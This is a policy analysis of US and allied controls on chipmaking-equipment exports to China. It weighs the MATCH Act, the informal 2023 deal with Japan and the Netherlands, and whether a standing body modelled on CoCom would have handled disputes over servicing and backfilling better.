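The MATCH Act's sponsors argue that diplomacy has left China too many ways to buy chipmaking equipment. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), Baumgartner's office said the bill would close "critical gaps". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, promised "a level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers", according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America’s chip making leadership*.

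They have a strong case on servicing. American companies gave up this income in 2022, partly in the expectation that allies would follow, and two administrations then failed to persuade the allies to do so. Moolenaar's phrase also suggests a commercial aim, which appears in the bill. The House substitute forbids officials to use the extension in a way that harms American companies' technological lead over allied ones. A Dutch MP suspected in 2022 that Washington's motives were partly economic, and this clause supports her, though it doesn't make the security argument false.

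According to ChinaTalk, Congress sees the bill as the logical result of allies failing to keep their commitments, but there is little evidence of such a failure. Reports in January 2023 said that the Netherlands would stop "at least some" immersion sales, and it did. Nothing in the public record shows that either ally promised to stop servicing machines, control every immersion machine or copy the American blacklist. American officials were still asking for limits on servicing in 2024 and 2025, and as far as their public accounts show, this was a new request rather than an attempt to enforce an old one. On these points, Congress seems to want more than the allies agreed to.

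Backfilling is the exception, because the allies did promise to prevent it. Whether their companies' later sales to restricted Chinese buyers broke that promise depends on how broad it was. Secrecy once protected the two governments from Beijing, but it now makes it hard for them to defend themselves in Washington because they cannot point to a published text that shows what they promised.

Informal bargaining produced controls quickly and kept them in place, but it failed in a narrower sense, because it gave the three governments no agreed way to decide what to do when American rules changed. The Dutch extended their controls in 2024 and 2025, so ChinaTalk goes too far in writing that years of negotiation achieved little. The servicing dispute supports the critics better. Washington raised the issue repeatedly, the allies did not agree, and neither side had a procedure for reaching a compromise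 or recording a refusal.

Even the bill's Senate text describes a diplomatic agreement, with "positive incentives" for the allies, as "the best and most sustainable path to alignment". It sets the penalty for missing the deadline but leaves officials to work out what the incentives should be.

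## Whether a standing body would have done better

The dispute over servicing dragged on partly because the three governments had no agreed way to revise their January 2023 understanding. A standing forum could have given them a procedure for doing so, but it might also have made the first agreement harder to reach. Two earlier arrangements help to separate these effects. CoCom was permanent and largely secret, while the coalition that restricted exports to Russia in 2022 was public and had no permanent body.

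### Four reasons to keep a deal informal

*Why are some international agreements informal?* (Charles Lipson, 1991) gives four reasons why governments choose informal agreements: to avoid a formal and visible pledge, to avoid ratification, to settle matters quickly and quietly, and to stay free to change or drop the agreement. A treaty makes a promise more credible because each government stakes its reputation on keeping it. An informal agreement has a less certain status, which Lipson thinks is why it is useful. Informal agreements can still settle very important matters. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States let the Soviet Union know that it expected to remove its own missiles from Turkey, but kept this concession out of the public settlement.

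The chip case fits the wish for low visibility best. Nearly four years later, none of the three governments has published the terms.

The evidence on speed is more mixed. In late 2022 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, expected to reach an agreement with allies within nine months, according to CSIS. The Washington talks ended less than four months after the American rules of October 2022, which is fast compared with treaties. Among Lipson's examples, the first US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms took more than two years to negotiate, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty took eight. But the agreement didn't stop any sales until the Japanese and Dutch controls took effect in July and September 2023, which was about as long as Raimondo had expected the agreement itself to take.

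The wish to avoid ratification can explain why the three governments signed no treaty, but not why they didn't set up a committee. Lipson points to the Panama Canal treaties of the 1970s, one of which passed the US Senate with a single vote to spare. A treaty on chipmaking machines could have run into similar trouble, and the legislators debating it would have wanted to know the terms. But a standing forum does not need a treaty. Casey notes that American administrations have never sought formal approval from Congress to join an export control regime, because none of the regimes involved binding commitments.

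The chip case offers the least support for the argument that informal agreements are easy to revise. They are easy to change when everyone wants the same change, but the Dutch and Japanese did not want to stop their companies from servicing machines. Even when an ally agreed to a change, it had to amend its national rules. Lipson's point about flexibility also covers the freedom to drop an agreement, which the governments did not use.

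Verdier, in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance*, identifies another problem with informal agreements. A government negotiating a formal agreement can show it is serious by going through something difficult in advance, such as a ratification fight, or by making a commitment that it would suffer for breaking. Informal partners lack these signals, so a government that wants to cooperate cannot tell in advance whether its partner is one that always gains from cheating, and it risks being exploited.

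The January 2023 understanding partly avoided this problem because the allies followed it with published rules that cost their own companies sales. Those rules showed commitment much as a treaty might have. The allies gave no comparable public signal about how they would treat licence applications or how far their promise on backfilling went, and members of Congress later came to distrust them on both matters.

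### CoCom's lists and vetoes

CoCom shows that an informal agreement can still have a standing forum. According to Casey, the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Denmark and Norway had agreed on lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc and set up the committee by January 1950. Japan joined later, so both allies in the 2023 talks, Japan and the Netherlands, had belonged to such a body for decades. American officials wanted Britain to lead the original negotiations because they thought other governments would then be more willing to join.

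Senior officials set general policy in a Consultative Group, which rarely met. Experts from the member countries did the regular work in the Coordinating Committee, from which CoCom took its name. They shared information and drew up detailed lists of goods, and every member had to agree before the lists changed. Each government then put the changes into its own law.

Members also had some control over each other's sales. A government had to notify the others when it exported certain listed goods. To sell the most sensitive ones to a forbidden destination, it had to ask for a "general exception", and a single objection could block the sale. Under a separate no-undercut rule, once one member had refused a licence to export a product to a particular country, the others could not license the same product for that country.

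The no-undercut rule in effect banned backfilling, and it included a clear test for whether a member had broken it. At the meetings, each government also learned what the others were willing to give up, so it could judge whether its own companies' losses served any purpose.

Under CoCom's rules, the Dutch government would have asked for an exception before granting ASML the licence that it partly revoked at the start of 2024. The United States could have objected then, before ASML had begun to rely on the licence. But the Netherlands and Japan would also have gained a say over American exports, and could have objected when the second Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell H20 chips to China.

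Although members had equal voting rights, the United States asked for the most exceptions and vetoed the most requests from others. Its partners noticed this, according to Casey.

CoCom did not end disagreement over how much to control either, and a standing body gives allies a regular chance to loosen controls as well as tighten them. American officials often wanted a near-total embargo, which cost the United States relatively little because it depended less on exports than Western Europe did. American exports to Eastern Europe fell from $350 million in 1947 to less than $10 million in 1952. The Korean War and the first Soviet atomic bomb led the Europeans to accept a broad embargo for a while, but by the mid-1950s they had pressed CoCom to start removing goods from its lists.

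Washington also made smaller deals outside CoCom while CoCom still existed. From 1984 it coordinated with Japan, and later with Canada, on supercomputer controls that went beyond what CoCom required. Few countries could make supercomputers, just as few can make advanced lithography machines. This is good evidence that CoCom's absence was not the only reason the 2023 talks took place in a small group. The United States might well have gone to The Hague and Tokyo first even if CoCom had still existed.

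### The Battle Act, the pipeline and Toshiba

Congress backed CoCom with the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, known as the Battle Act, which declared that the United States should give no military, economic or financial aid to a country that failed to embargo strategic shipments to the Soviet bloc. Just Security presents the MATCH Act as a modern equivalent, a penalty to back a voluntary regime. The comparison is fair in that both put pressure on allies, but the MATCH Act would bring an ally's companies under American law rather than cut off its aid.

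CoCom's members may not have cooperated only because of the threat. Before the act passed, Britain and France were already worried about Soviet weapons and had led the negotiations over the first lists. In 1953 the American agency that reported to Congress under the act insisted that the controls rested on "mutual accord and voluntary action", though it had an interest in saying so because it needed to reassure both American and European critics.

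The same report revealed the existence of CoCom, which officials disclosed to answer complaints from members of Congress that the allies were not doing their share. Casey attributes some of CoCom's early success to secrecy, because voters in several European countries might have rejected a public arrangement. Allies that rely on the United States to keep an arrangement secret therefore have to worry about Congress as well as the administration, whether or not they meet in a committee.

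CoCom could not prevent the 1982 dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline either. The United States had belonged to it with its allies for more than thirty years, but still applied American law to companies on their territory when it could not persuade them. Moyer and Mabry, whom Casey quotes, thought the timing of the order had much to do with the allies' failure to reach a lasting consensus at their Versailles summit that year, and that Washington meant it as a signal to its allies as well as to Moscow.

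The worst known breach of CoCom's controls came in the early 1980s, when two companies, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk of Norway, sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controllers that could be used to make quieter submarine propellers. Both countries were CoCom members, but an employee rather than the committee first reported the sales. One lesson Casey draws is that export controls depend on business people and their staff accepting the policy as legitimate. Governments can encourage that by explaining what a control is for. Secret committees and quiet bilateral talks both make such explanations difficult.

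### Why the coalition against Russia could be public

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led to a very different kind of cooperation, though it did not involve founding an institution. The United States began to require a licence to send any item on its control list to Russia or Belarus, and its policy was to refuse applications. On the day the invasion began, the White House announced that the European Union, Australia, Japan, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had already told it of their plans for parallel action. As the coalition grew, Washington published the list of countries it exempted from its new requirements.

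Casey distinguishes three practical aims of export controls: keeping goods from a foreign buyer, keeping a country's own firms from supplying them, and showing disapproval. Showing disapproval requires publicity, whereas a government can keep a machine from a Chinese factory without announcing it. The controls on Russia were partly a public response to an attack, so publicity was useful in itself. The invasion also gave every government a reason for the controls that its voters already understood. In January 2023 there was no comparable event to explain why the Netherlands should suddenly restrict immersion machines.

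European governments also saw the war as a direct threat to their own security. Their views of China have varied more, and some regard it mainly as an economic partner or competitor. Allied toolmakers had no Russian customers comparable to their Chinese ones. Europe depended on Russia most for gas, and controls on European exports did not cut off those imports. Moscow could still use gas to retaliate, so an open coalition carried some risk, but the invasion had made governments much more willing to accept it.

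A public agreement can make controls easier to adopt. Japanese law allows export controls only in certain circumstances, one of which is to carry out an international agreement, and Casey writes that Japan could join the controls on Russia because they were internationally coordinated. But a public agreement was not essential for controls on chip equipment, since Japan and the Netherlands both found a legal basis for theirs in 2023 without admitting to any agreement.

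The coalition's rules still differed despite the publicity. Hausmann, Schetter and Yildirim (2022), whom Casey cites, compared the American and European bans on exports to Russia. Of the product categories banned by at least one side, both had banned about half, the European Union alone 31 percent, and the United States alone 19 percent. Washington and its partners spent much of the following year bringing their lists closer together. The rules of an open coalition can therefore diverge much as the chip allies' rules did, but researchers could measure the gap in this case because both sides had published their lists.

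### What the present alternatives involve

A committee of the House of Representatives called for a new CoCom in 1999, long before the chip controls, and critics replied that it was politically unworkable. The idea returned in the 2020s as a "fifth regime" alongside the four existing ones for nuclear goods, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and conventional arms. In February 2023, within a month of the Washington talks, Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official who had been negotiating with the Dutch, said, "I believe we need a fifth mechanism outside the existing ones" (Casey). So at least one of the main American negotiators wanted a standing body but was willing to make the chip deal without waiting for it.

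Just Security proposes a "CoCom 2.0" made up of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. The members would start with controls on chipmaking equipment and later extend them to the rest of the chip supply chain. The arrangement would cover German component makers and South Korean toolmakers, the main suppliers missing from the 2023 deal. The proposal is less clear about how the members would make decisions than about who they should be. It matters a great deal whether one member could veto another's sale, as in CoCom, or whether each would make the final decision on its own licences.

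The proposal relies on the STRIDE Act, a bill that a House member introduced in November 2025 with four cosponsors, all Republicans. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April 2026, the same day as the MATCH Act, according to AIP's *Semiconductor Technology Resilience, Integrity, and Defense Enhancement (STRIDE) Act of 2025*. The bill would direct the secretary of state to work out a "shared set of objectives" with allies on export controls for chipmaking equipment, materials, design software and skilled people. The materials would include specialty gases and photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography.

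Just Security is generous in writing that the STRIDE Act would effectively create a core coordinating mechanism. The duty the act describes falls on American officials, who could try to meet it through separate talks with each ally, and Congress cannot oblige the Dutch or Japanese governments to share the objectives.

Pax Silica already exists, but it requires less of its members. The United States launched it in December 2025 to reduce reliance on China. The Netherlands attended the launch without signing, then joined on 23 June 2026 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). The European Commission signed the same day. Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia were already members. Sjoerdsma, who signed for the Netherlands, said it was crucial to act together with European partners.

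Sjoerdsma was lobbying against the MATCH Act on the same trip, so he clearly did not think that joining Pax Silica would settle the dispute over ASML's sales. Coordinating supply chains is a much looser commitment than promising to refuse a licence. Governments sign public declarations quite readily when they keep control over the decisions that cost their companies money. By 2023, for example, 25 governments had joined a voluntary code of conduct on exports that could be used to violate human rights, such as surveillance technology.

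Taiwan seems to have accepted a firmer obligation in its trade agreement with the United States. According to Just Security, Article 5.2 requires Taiwan to incorporate the foreign direct product rule into its own export regulations, in return for better trading terms and access to the American market. If Taiwan must therefore keep matching the American rules as they change, the two countries' rules will be updated together without a vote on each change. The Netherlands could not easily make the same deal, because the European Union negotiates trade agreements for its members.

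Washington has also rewarded matching controls without negotiating a joint text. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced worldwide licence requirements for quantum computers, some chipmaking tools and several other advanced technologies, with an exception for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. Exporters can send the listed items to those countries without applying for individual licences. The December 2024 exemption covers sales from the exempt countries to China, but in both cases the United States decides which countries qualify.

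| Option | What partners take on | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| CoCom 2.0 (proposal) | Common controls on chipmaking equipment, and later on other parts of the supply chain | Similar rules for competing companies |
| STRIDE Act (bill) | Nothing unless they agree to it in talks | Depends on the talks |
| Pax Silica | Coordination of chip and AI supply chains | Closer ties with Washington |
| US-Taiwan trade agreement | Export rules that match American ones | Better trading terms and market access |
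| Licence exception of September 2024 | Equivalent controls on the same items | Listed items without individual licences |

### Common updates, shared costs and protection from Washington

The best argument for a standing body is that it could have kept the three countries' rules aligned. A committee could have discussed each American change in advance and set a common starting date.

This would not have made lawmaking much faster, since the European Union is slow to update its list even after its member states have agreed on the changes at Wassenaar. The gain would have come from countries starting to write their rules at the same time. Suppose three countries each need six months to write a rule. If they all start together, their companies have to stop selling at the same time, but if two start only when the first has finished, their companies can sell freely for six months longer than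 the first country's.

Under a joint timetable, the first country ready to act must wait for the others. In October 2022, this delay would have given Chinese chipmakers longer to stockpile. Joint updates therefore work better for revising controls than for introducing them, at least if the members can keep their plans secret.

A standing body could also have spread the commercial losses more evenly. According to CSIS, when China launched Project 909 in the 1990s to develop its own chips, Japanese, Dutch and German manufacturers sold it sensitive chipmaking equipment while American regulators were still discussing their own companies' applications. A no-undercut rule would have prevented further sales, but only once Washington had refused those applications. The same rule today would give the three governments an agreed test for backfilling, and American toolmakers would no longer have to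 guess what the allies had promised.

A no-undercut rule would help least with lithography, where there would be no American refusal for ASML or Nikon to undercut. It would matter much more for deposition and etching tools, which both American and Japanese companies sell. It could also cover servicing, but only if the allies agreed to treat repairs like sales, which they have declined to do.

Even under equal rules, some allies would lose more than others. Just Security argues that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would benefit because they would no longer compete with Chinese buyers for ASML's deep ultraviolet machines, but ASML would lose those buyers. CoCom did not solve this problem by itself. The United States combined it with foreign aid and more open trade among the allies, so a new body would probably need similar help for the members that gave up most.

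A committee could also have helped handle accusations. In June 2026 ASML denied an American claim that one of its most advanced machines had reached China in breach of the controls, according to Gore-Langton, and nobody has published evidence for the claim. In a committee, American officials could have confidentially shown Dutch and Japanese experts any evidence they had. They can also do this bilaterally, but a regular procedure would make it harder to leave a serious accusation unresolved.

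The hope that a standing body would protect allies from unilateral American action has much less support. In the pipeline dispute, the United States was prepared to override its partners even while it sat on a committee with them. A Dutch official in a new CoCom could object to the MATCH Act there, but could not stop Congress from passing it. Congress could protect allies by exempting members of the new body in American law, but it would also have to leave that exemption alone, and the MATCH Act's sponsors want to change the one allies already have.

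### Visibility, vetoes and unequal power

The first objection to a standing body is that a visible committee would have left the Dutch and Japanese governments with much less deniability toward China. This was a serious concern in early 2023, when neither had yet published a rule. CoCom's members avoided the problem for a few years by keeping the whole committee secret, but the leak of January 2023 makes it hard to believe that a new body would have stayed secret for long.

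CoCom lasted for 41 years after the United States revealed it, which suggests that a standing body can survive exposure. But Casey points out that the European economy is more closely tied to China than it was to the Soviet Union, so China has more ways to retaliate against members. The Dutch government was still willing to join Pax Silica, an American initiative against dependence on China, once the European Commission would join with it. This shows that open membership can be acceptable when the commitments are light, but not that the Netherlands would have accepted an open committee on export licences.

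The objection has also weakened, because a new body would reveal much less in 2026 than it would have in January 2023. The controls on the best immersion machines are now on a public European list, and Dutch ministers argue openly with Washington about the rest.

Vetoes are a smaller problem than Wassenaar's experience suggests. The Netherlands and Japan could already refuse any American request in separate talks, so a formal veto would not have given them much more power to block controls on their own companies. Vetoes would be a bigger problem if South Korea and Taiwan joined, since they have interests as buyers of the equipment. Washington would also be at a disadvantage if every change to a common list needed consensus, as it did in CoCom, because it could not relax the list by itself when it wanted a trade deal with China.

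Power would be unequal in any of these arrangements. CoCom's members had equal votes, yet the United States could threaten their aid or negotiate around the committee, and in 1982 it applied its own law. A standing forum can still help smaller members. The Netherlands and Japan could have used one to compare what Washington had told each of them and agree on a common answer about servicing. But some allies may prefer less responsibility. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, said in an interview quoted by Casey that American jurisdiction annoys some allies, while others are glad when Washington imposes controls that they lack the legal power or political will to impose themselves. Those in the second group would gain little from joining a committee that made them share the blame.

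Founding a standing body first would probably have been a mistake. CoCom took most of 1949 to negotiate, even though its founders agreed more about the threat they faced than the chip allies do about China. A similar delay after October 2022 would have let ASML and Nikon sell their best immersion machines without restriction for longer. It would also have forced the Dutch and Japanese governments to defend an institution before they had written any rules.

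The case for a small committee grew much stronger once the Netherlands and Japan had published their rules in the summer of 2023. They and the United States could have met confidentially a few times a year, told each other about refused licences, and set an annual date for revising their lists, all without a treaty, a secretariat or a veto over each other's sales. Even an agreed expiry date would have helped by forcing them to review how the deal was working and how its costs were divided before renewing it. None of this would have made the Netherlands and Japan agree to stop servicing machines. But the minutes would have recorded their refusal, and American officials could have shown those minutes to members of Congress who believed the allies had broken a promise.
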